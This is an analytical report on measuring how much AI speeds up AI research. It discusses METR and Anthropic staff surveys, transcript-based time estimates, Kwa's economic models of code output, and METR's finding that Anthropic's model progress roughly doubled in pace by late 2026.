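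A frontier developer could measure part of the effect on its own staff by copying METR's pilot. It could give each new model to a random half of a research team for a few weeks while the other half kept the old one. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the refusals that undermined METR's second trial would be less of a problem. This would measure how much the new model sped up work compared with the old one, but not compared with using no AI.

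## How far can developers' own estimates be trusted?

Anthropic's research staff estimated in March 2026 that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The true gain was probably well below that, and Anthropic also expects it was lower. Such estimates still matter because trials provide little evidence about work at frontier developers, and because Anthropic has used staff surveys to help decide whether a new model crosses a safety threshold.

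### Anthropic's staff surveys

Most of the results come from system cards. In May 2025, Anthropic included a survey of internal use in the card for Claude Opus 4. For Claude Opus 4.5 that November, it recruited 18 technical staff, mainly from the 30 people who used Claude Code most. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own AI research and engineering, took notes, and estimated how much it raised their productivity.

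Heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, so for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic chose 16 people from a wider range of roles, including infrastructure and maintenance. In its report on how it uses Claude, Anthropic described a March poll about Mythos Preview, which 130 employees from its research teams answered. The table converts percentage gains into factors, so a gain of 100 percent becomes 2×.

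| Date | Model | People asked | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | 2× | 3.2× |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of roles | 2× | 2.5× |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | About 4× | About 4× (geometric) |

In the two small surveys, one person's answer could change the mean noticeably. Estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3× to 8×. If only one person answered 8×, removing that answer would lower the mean from about 2.5× to 2.2×. The geometric mean that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview gives very high answers less weight.

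Although Opus 4.6 was the newer model, the mean fell between the first two surveys, probably because Anthropic had asked fewer heavy users. The doubling of the median a month later is also hard to interpret, because the sample changed along with the model, and the question may have too. Anthropic ran no new survey for Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, and said it expected to focus on more direct measurements of uplift.

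Anthropic has also changed how it uses the numbers. Before the Opus 4.5 survey, it set two conditions for concluding that the model could not do an entry-level researcher's job: fewer than half of the participants believed the model completely automated a junior researcher, and the median productivity estimate was below 3×. Mythos Preview's median of 4× would have failed the second condition. Anthropic had warned that these thresholds were likely to change, and for Mythos Preview it relied mainly on what it saw in daily use, where the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

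Anthropic also asked the 16 people in its Opus 4.6 survey whether three months of work on tools and supporting software would probably make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. When Anthropic contacted the five who had answered positively, they all either had been thinking of an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

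The follow-up probably made those five answers more accurate, but a short conversation changing nearly a third of the sample's answers is worrying. The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic reports no such conversations with the other eleven people, some of whom might have moved the other way. In a separate survey of 18 people about Mythos Preview, one person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic suspected these numbers would also fall after a conversation, but did not check this time.

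### Four times what?

Anthropic says the staff it polled in March compared their output with Mythos Preview to their output without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The Mythos Preview system card had included less detail about the poll question. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complained that a 4× productivity uplift could mean several very different things.

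Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold gain could mean that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that AI was as useful as having four times as many similar employees, which is worth much less because extra people have to coordinate and some tasks can't start until others are finished. Or it could mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, even if some of them weren't worth doing by hand.

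Greenblatt thought the first meaning was very unlikely to fit the facts. His own guess for it was about 1.55×, or 1.75× for research engineering alone, and he believed well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5× than 4×. He had little confidence in these numbers, which, like the poll's, are estimates rather than measurements. They don't necessarily contradict the poll, because someone can do certain projects four times as fast while the rest of the job takes as long as before.

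Anthropic expected the true uplift to be "somewhat lower" than 4×, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the details of the question. It still thought that a significant fraction of its technical staff could plausibly be doing their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

In the early weeks of using Mythos Preview internally, some Anthropic staff also said that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic looked mainly at positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff underrated. The poll took place in March, before the model's announcement in April, so some respondents may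 have relied on similar early impressions.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed a wider group with more carefully worded questions. The 349 technical workers included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but using AI agents to code for only seven months.

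The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about value in three ways: how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have delivered without AI. The medians for these questions ranged from 1.4× to 2×.

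That range is a reason for caution, because two of the questions should have implied nearly the same gain. Someone who would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI would have delivered about half of its value in one month. A respondent who answers "two months" but also says they would have delivered 70 percent of the value has reported gains of 2× and 1.4× for the same work. METR found a meaningful discrepancy of this kind, which it had not expected.

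METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses because they had many problems, but about two thirds of respondents had at least one warning sign in their answers. By far the most common problem was an impossible division of working time. A different filtering cut-off would hardly change the value estimates, but it could change the median speed estimate.

METR found reason to doubt most of the largest claims. It looked closely at seven people who had answered 10× or more to at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described results that didn't match what METR knew of agents' abilities. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining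 two.

### Why speed runs ahead of value

Suppose a researcher spends 39 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, which AI doesn't speed up, and one hour having an agent build a dashboard for her data. Without AI, the dashboard would have taken 40 hours and all her work 79, so she can truthfully report that AI made her about twice as fast. But if the dashboard is worth as much to her project as two hours of her usual work, AI has raised the value of her week by 2.5 percent, from the equivalent of 40 hours of her usual work to 41.

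METR had expected many cases like this and was surprised that the gap between its speed and value results wasn't larger. Speed can also understate the benefit, because AI sometimes lets people do more valuable work that they couldn't have done at all without it. Value is closer to what matters for AI progress, but it is harder to judge. A researcher can roughly estimate how many hours a dashboard would have taken her without AI, but she would have more trouble estimating how much less her month's work would have been worth to her team.

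Anthropic's March question partly dealt with this problem by referring to projects that people would have worked on even without AI. This wording excludes whole projects that AI made worthwhile, but not necessarily extra tasks within a project, such as the dashboard. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys tend to think about the tasks they do now that they have AI, which would make their estimates too high.

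### Estimating time from transcripts

Records of people's work with AI offer a partial check on their estimates. METR studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-5 read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. METR compared this with the time each person had spent, which it estimated by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. For example, if someone typed in 24 such periods (4 hours) and GPT-5 estimated that the work would have taken 16 hours without AI, the time saving would be 4×.

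The savings per person ranged from about 1.5× to about 13×. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR considers these figures a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain because several features of the method inflate them.

The transcripts cover only tasks for which people chose to use Claude Code, presumably because they expected it to help. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, with a time saving of 4×, and four hours in meetings. The same work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall gain is 2.5×. Even that may overstate the value of AI. If she split her days equally between coding and meetings before she had AI, the work she did in one of those eight-hour days would now take five hours, a gain of only 1.6×.

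In a sample of eight pull requests by one employee, METR found that work the employee would not otherwise have done made up about 47 percent of the estimated time without AI. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27 percent of the work people did with Claude's help was work they would not otherwise have done.

GPT-5 probably overestimated how long the work would have taken by hand. METR compared its estimates with people's for 34 transcripts. On average the model came within a factor of two or three, but in most cases its estimate was longer. Its estimates assumed a generic experienced engineer, whereas staff tend to specialise and so work faster. It also tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaining. The count of ten-minute periods may also lead to overstating the time saved, since it misses time that somebody spends reading Claude's code without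 typing.

The figure for Claude Code is only a soft upper bound on the total gain from AI, because the transcripts leave out other uses of AI. A person who gained even more from AI in work other than coding could exceed it, though METR thinks this is unlikely for its own staff.

METR also asked several of these employees how much faster Claude Code had made that day's work. All their answers were lower than the estimates from the transcripts, which is unusual because people more often overestimate AI's help. But these people worked at METR, and the transcript method probably overestimates the speedup.

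### The direction of the errors

METR's 2025 trial gives the clearest evidence that people misjudge how they would work without AI, since the developers in it overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents to METR's later survey made the same proportional error, their 2× estimate would be about 1.3×, and Anthropic's 4× estimate would be about 2.7×. This is only an illustration, because nobody has made the same comparison for the tools of 2026. People who now work with agents every day may judge them better, but their memory of working without AI is getting older.

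Changes in which tasks people do raise their estimates if they think about their current tasks. They lower the estimates if people think only of the tasks they had before AI, because people then leave out any worthwhile work that AI has added.

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and METR worries that they had thought unusually hard about AI or had unusual views about using it. That probably raised the result, because respondents who used AI more also reported larger gains. METR's own staff, by contrast, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that knowing about its earlier findings made their answers more accurate, but they may instead have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI.

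Pressure to adopt AI probably raises estimates too. Employees whose managers expect them to use it have a reason to report that it works, and Anthropic also makes the product its employees are expected to use. METR describes the March survey as a poll on Slack, a workplace chat service. If colleagues could see each other's answers, the pressure would have been stronger. Workers who fear being replaced have a reason to give lower estimates. None of these surveys measured either effect.

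Anthropic has reasons to want both high and low estimates. A large productivity gain is good advertising for Claude. In a safety assessment, however, a high estimate or a positive answer about replacing researchers could trigger stricter requirements, so the company benefits from low numbers. These incentives could affect which questions the company asks, which answers it follows up, and how it summarizes the results, even if every employee answers honestly.

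### METR's review of the Risk Report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

METR considered Anthropic's survey of its staff little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Only 16 people were surveyed, so the mistake affected about 6 percent of the answers, but correcting it would hardly have changed the overall result.

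METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had not considered that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. Even if all 16 employees had correctly answered that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, the model might still have made existing researchers much faster.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

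### Better surveys

One reason to ask people anyway is that a survey is much cheaper than a trial, can cover many kinds of work and is easy to run inside an AI company. For a model that hasn't been released, outsiders may have little other evidence. Greenblatt criticises the 4× figure but still considers the views of employees, managers and leaders one of the best available ways to assess uplift at AI companies.

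Repeated surveys can also show a trend even if every answer is too high. METR's respondents put the value of AI at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026. If they overstated both by a factor of 1.5, the true values would be about 0.87× and 1.33×, but the growth would still be about 54 percent. The growth estimate holds only if the bias was the same for both dates, which the survey can't establish. Both figures also came from the same people at the same time, and someone impressed by today's agents may remember last year's tools as worse than they seemed then.

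METR wants to question the same participants again to track their answers over time. It could then compare their median forecast of 2.5× for March 2027 with what they report that month. A large gap would show that their forecasts were poor, but a match would not prove either number right, since participants could be wrong by the same factor both times.

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, define it carefully, and use a large enough sample. It would also prioritize estimates from managers and productivity researchers over people's estimates of their own gains. Managers may be more objective about an employee's work, and they can compare what different people deliver. But a manager who has championed the tools also has a stake in the answer.

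Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about them in detail, even if they don't represent the whole staff. That would reduce the kind of confusion Anthropic found in its Opus 4.6 survey. The risk is that people with a strong interest in AI forecasting already have firm views about how fast AI is advancing. He would also prefer an outside organisation to run the survey the same way at several companies, which would reduce the influence of any one company's interests.

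The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29 percent of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. METR considers this weak evidence, because a model estimated the salaries, the answers varied enormously, and an employer gets much of the benefit from an employee's extra work. In a future survey, METR would like to ask employers similar questions and to take AI away from some participants for a month, so that people have to name the payment they would really accept.

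## What does a share of code imply about the speed of research?

The AI-written share of a company's code does not by itself show how much faster its research is going. The total amount of code is more informative. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By one estimate based on that increase, its researchers get roughly two and a half times as much done. AI progress would speed up by less than that, because it also depends on compute.

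### Why the share is not enough

AI can write 80 percent of the code without making people five times as fast. Coding is only part of their job, they spend time requesting and checking the AI's code, and most of Claude's code at Anthropic adds to what people would have written rather than replacing it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speed-up. He guessed that a share of 90 percent would make engineers less than twice as productive. AI makes low-value code easy to produce, and staff at a company that sells a coding tool may use it as much as possible to test it and learn to work with it. Both effects raise the share much more than they raise useful output. One reader replied that a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising, because good companies merge only code that meets their standards. But correct, well-written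 code can still do something that hardly matters.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the time this part used to take, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and AI makes her eight times as fast at it. The speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/8), or 1.78. A project that used to take 40 hours now takes 22.5, of which 20 are for other work and 2.5 for coding. The speed-up can't exceed 2, however fast the coding gets.

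Anthropic uses the law to explain why human code review has become a bottleneck. It has the same problem outside engineering, where staff using capable models now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed piece of work. A researcher who can code eight times as fast will probably change what she does, for example by testing an idea in three ways instead of one. The speedup calculated from the law does not include the value of those extra tests.

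### Kwa's estimate

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, allowed for such changes in an analysis from July 2026. He started from the eightfold rise in the amount of code, not from coding speed, and asked how much more research value each person now produces. His simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

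The exponent β is the share of a researcher's time spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at 0.5. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This is an uplift in the strict sense, meaning AI helps as much as if every researcher worked 2.83 times as fast at everything.

The result is above Amdahl's ceiling of 2 because the mix of work has changed. In the Amdahl example, the researcher's week yields 1.78 times as much code and 1.78 times as much other work. In Kwa's example, it yields eight times as much code and the same amount of other work. His formula gives that week a higher value because he assumes extra code is worth something even without extra planning or analysis.

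How much extra code speeds up research depends on how well code can substitute for other work. Kwa compares close substitutes to butter and margarine, and strict complements to left and right shoes. In research, running many cheap experiments can partly replace careful thought about which one to run. But the code for an experiment is useless if nobody has time to analyse the results.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0 for strict complements and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula. Kwa repeated his calculation with a more general formula that allows other values:

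uplift = (β × *g*^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

Here *g* is how much more code a person produces per hour of coding. Nobody outside Anthropic knows *g*, but Kwa could work out what it would have to be for total code to rise eightfold. His results, with β at 0.5, include these:

| σ | Coding speed needed | Share of time spent coding now | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | About 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
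| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because coding speed and time spent coding offset each other. If σ is 0.5, code is of limited use without other work, so a researcher with a 40-hour week cuts her coding from 20 hours to about 7. She must code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code in that time, and she gains 13 hours for everything else. If σ is 2, code can replace much of the other work, so she codes for about 33 hours. She needs to code only 4.8 times as fast, but she has 7 hours left for other work.

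The match is partly a coincidence, because σ matters least when code rises by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. But the estimate would still be fairly stable with a smaller increase. If code had risen 4.4-fold, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 would lower the uplift only from 2.23 to 1.97.

Coding speed alone would be a much worse starting point than the amount of code, because the amount also reflects how much time people choose to spend on coding. If coding is eight times as fast, the uplift is 1.78 for strict complements and 4.5 when σ is 2.

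Amdahl's calculation assumes that code and other work are strict complements, so every unit of code needs a matching unit of other work. Under that assumption, a researcher who used to spend half her time coding and now codes instantly could do twice as much other work, so she would have a use for only twice as much code. The calculation therefore can't describe a company where equally useful code has risen eightfold. Kwa also thinks that σ is at least 0.5, because lower values would mean that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast as before and spend less than 17 percent of their time coding.

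This argument assumes that the new lines are as useful as the old ones, and it can be run in reverse to test that assumption. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated a similar elasticity for software development at 0.25. With that value, Kwa's formula can account for the eightfold rise in code only if coding is about 270 times as fast and takes up less than 2 percent of researchers' time. Neither is plausible, so either AI research differs a lot from the software work they studied, or much of the eightfold rise is not useful code.

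### How much of the new code counts?

If half of the time is spent on coding, Kwa's simple formula gives an uplift above 2 only if useful code has risen more than fourfold. The estimate therefore falls below 2 only if the objections reduce the eightfold rise by at least half.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. Kwa compared the finished work of the ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI. He estimates that they added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95 percent interval 1.22 to 2.57), though he calls this central estimate sketchy. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, for which the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.09.

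Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the eightfold figure by more than a factor of about 2. At the end of 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of Anthropic's code, output per person was 2.5 times its old level. It has since risen to eight times the old level, and Kwa believes that newer models are not much wordier than those Anthropic was using then. Even if wordier code explained the entire rise to 2.5, a further 3.2-fold rise would remain, which gives an uplift of about 1.8. However, his evidence on the newer models is anecdotal, and he accepts that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it become bloated.

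AI probably helps less with code where mistakes matter more, and Kwa's second model separates this high-stakes code from the rest. Kwa assumes that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code, for example 2.4-fold against 13.8-fold, and that the two kinds of code are poor substitutes for each other. Under these assumptions, much of the eightfold rise consists of less important lines, and the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Correcting for wordiness lowers it further, to between 1.84 and 2.08.

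These ranges assume that low-stakes code took up 30 to 90 percent of coding time before AI. The formulas in Kwa's appendix use slightly inconsistent weights for the two kinds of code. Consistent weights would move the ranges only a little, to about 2.4–2.8 without the correction for wordiness and 1.9–2.1 with it.

Kwa rejects a more extreme version, in which AI speeds up a small amount of low-stakes code more than 20-fold and helps with almost nothing else. He argues that researchers now write very little code of any kind by hand, and he cites METR's survey, in which a wide range of engineers and researchers reported gains of around 2×.

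Some of the new code has so little value that people would not have written it without AI. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. He argues that his general formula already gives extra code less and less value when code and other work are complements. A further discount is therefore needed only if people produce even more of this code than the formula predicts.

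He also suggests a lower limit on its value. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speed-up on such code. Suppose a tool would take 25 hours to write by hand but one hour with AI. Someone who sensibly spends that hour must expect the tool to be worth at least an hour of ordinary coding by hand. Each of the 25 hours it would have taken is therefore worth at least 4 percent of an hour of core work.

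That limit is too low to protect the estimate. If 56 percent of the merged lines were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the eightfold rise would be equivalent to only a fourfold rise, and the uplift would be 2.

People may also write more code simply because they enjoy working with an agent. In his models, Kwa infers the value of code from the time people spend on it, so he assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way best serves research. He calls this assumption somewhat dubious and notes that convenience and company policy also affect how people spend their time, but he expects such influences to be secondary. He also thinks the developers in METR's 2025 trial overrated AI partly because they were inexperienced, and Anthropic's staff are not inexperienced. But he has no measurement of how much coding people at Anthropic do for fun, and he expects the problem to grow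 as AI makes coding faster.

Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept his assumptions or conclusion. One of them, Nate Rush, considers a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. In Rush's example, AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. Useful code would then have risen only about 2.7-fold (8 ÷ 3), for which the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

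Rush is also more concerned than Kwa about whose code the figure covers. Anthropic divides its merged code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months, a group that can include product engineers and even salespeople as well as researchers. Kwa argues that occasional coders would lower the average, so they are unlikely to explain the rise. He accepts that research would have gained less if the increase were concentrated in other jobs. That is plausible, since Anthropic's code includes products such as Claude Code.

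Rush's caution seems justified. Kwa shows that any one of these problems would have to be large to bring the uplift below 2, but several moderate ones together could do so, because their effects multiply.

### The share of time spent coding

Kwa also assumes that researchers spent half of their time coding before AI. He chose this value because it was roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The table applies his simple formula to three values of β.

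| Rise in useful code | Uplift if β = 0.3 | Uplift if β = 0.5 | Uplift if β = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-fold, counting every line equally | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.29 |
| 4.4-fold, after Kwa's correction for wordiness | 1.56 | 2.09 | 2.81 |
| 2.7-fold, as in Rush's example | 1.34 | 1.63 | 1.99 |

If researchers spent only 30 percent of their time coding, the uplift would be below 2 even if every new line were as good as the old ones. If they spent 70 percent, it would be close to 2 even in Rush's example. The choice of β therefore matters far more than the choice of σ.

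The eightfold rise in lines is the only number in these calculations that Anthropic has measured and published. The time shares, the elasticity and the value of the extra code are assumptions, and the correction for wordiness is based on data from other programmers who used older models. Anthropic could replace some of these assumptions with data from its own records. For example, if its researchers now spend much less of their time coding than before, σ is below 1.

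The estimate could also be too low, because Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Code output was also still growing, and by his rough projection it was more than ten times its old level by the end of June 2026. Overall, Kwa thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. Greenblatt's guess in April was 1.55, close to the result of Rush's example.

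### From researchers to AI progress

The step from researchers to AI progress uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb, from an article for Redwood Research, which also takes account of compute:

acceleration = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, a labour uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace of research through labour alone takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

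The exponents are not measured. Greenblatt considers values between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, which would put the acceleration between 1.37 and 2.07. A doubling would require an uplift of about 10 if the exponent is 0.3, or about 2.7 if it is 0.7.

The rule also covers only research into better methods. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to such research and the rest to larger training runs, whose growth doesn't speed up when researchers work faster. Making research 1.77 times as fast would therefore make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast (⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓). Doubling the speed of overall progress would require an uplift of about 5.3.

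This helps reconcile a large uplift with what Anthropic said when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Kwa quotes the company as saying that the acceleration due to AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. He thinks he and Anthropic are probably just estimating different quantities. Anthropic draws the same distinction in the model's system card, which gives a surveyed productivity gain of about 4× and an overall progress multiplier below 2×.

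The figure of 1.77 is fairly close to 2, but the statement came at the start of the quarter in which code output reached eight times its old level. In the previous quarter, output was 5.8 times that level, which gives an uplift of 2.4 under Kwa's simple formula. Under Greenblatt's rule, that uplift implies an acceleration of 1.6 for research and about 1.4 for AI progress as a whole. Any correction for wordy or barely useful code would lower these figures further.

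Research can also speed up by much more than a factor of 2 in total while AI's contribution is still below 2. In an example of Kwa's, compute grows eightfold in two years while uplift reaches 3.5. AI's contribution, through labour, has then just reached a factor of 2, and compute contributes a factor of 2.5, so research goes about five times as fast.

Anthropic and Greenblatt still disagree about how strongly progress depends on labour. Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of progress would require an uplift of about 40×, roughly ten times what it observed. If a single exponent applied throughout, it would have to be about 0.19 to match that estimate, compared with Greenblatt's 0.55, and a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by only 30 percent.

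Greenblatt is very sceptical of this estimate and believes that a true 40-fold uplift would far more than double the pace. He says that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubling the pace requires an uplift of around 8×. He suggests that Anthropic may only have meant that its staff would have to report 40× in surveys, which need not correspond to working 40 times as fast. The company has not published the model behind its estimate. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling, relying partly on internal measures of research acceleration that it does not publish either.

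## How much faster is AI development going as a whole?

In October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before the autumn of 2025, according to a METR assessment published on 5 November. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Both conclusions are uncertain, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The estimate covers only Anthropic, and only tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result.

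### METR's access to Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people looked for such a speed-up inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it examined, which also includes internal measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

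METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more than it had expected. METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions, while Anthropic decided which non-public information METR could publish.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data. It is funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

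### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

METR's main public evidence comes from a capability index, a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. One benchmark can't track progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of its tasks and later models pass nearly all of them. Anthropic's index, AECI, is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI.

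Epoch's index assumes that each model has a single level of capability, *C*, and each benchmark a single level of difficulty, *D*. The model's expected score is then

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Suppose *a* is 1 and two models have capabilities of 2 and 4. On a benchmark of difficulty 1, they would score 73 and 95 percent. On a benchmark of difficulty 4, they would score 12 and 50 percent. Fitting the formula to many models and benchmarks at once puts them all on one scale, so researchers can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 even if the two never took the same test.

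METR compared how fast scores on the index rose before and after October 2025. It could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it. METR's main result is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then, which would be like going from 10 points a year to 19. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

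| Basis of METR's estimate | Rate compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty because it reflects only possible errors in each model's score. The second row shows how the estimate changes when METR varies its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. The index has no natural unit, so METR has to assume how much harder the newest tasks are than the older ones. The estimated speedup grows with the assumed gap and nearly disappears if the gap is small. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

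Benchmarks that models have nearly solved make this worse. In Epoch's formula, going from 95 to 97 percent on a benchmark counts as much as going from 50 to 63 percent, so a few faulty questions can noticeably change a strong model's estimated capability. METR lists the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among the reasons its result could be wrong. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded in a later post on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

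METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's index may have understated how good its earlier models were, which would exaggerate the improvement since. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. Only the first explanation would be a reason to prefer the lower figure.

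The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which makes the later increase look larger. If the earlier rate had been 20 percent higher, the result would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

METR also used evidence other than the index to reach its overall estimate of about 2. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the estimate. Even the lowest alternative is above 1, so it is reasonable to conclude that Anthropic's progress on this kind of task has sped up, though the size of the increase is much less certain.

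### Other explanations for the faster pace

A steady increase in computing power can't explain an acceleration. If training compute triples every year, it contributes about the same amount of progress each year. To cause an acceleration, that growth would have to speed up, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Compute for experiments is harder to rule out from the public evidence. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to R&D compute, which includes experiments as well as the final training runs.

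Alternatively, one unusually strong model may have lifted the trend. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. He argues that the scores of newer, unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to METR's 1.9. Including these models does make a sustained change look more likely, but a year is a short period for fitting a trend.

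The most serious objection concerns a change in training methods. Around 2024, developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, including ECI, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that the acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, whose rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025. On this view, METR may have measured the same gain from reasoning training, which reached Anthropic a year later.

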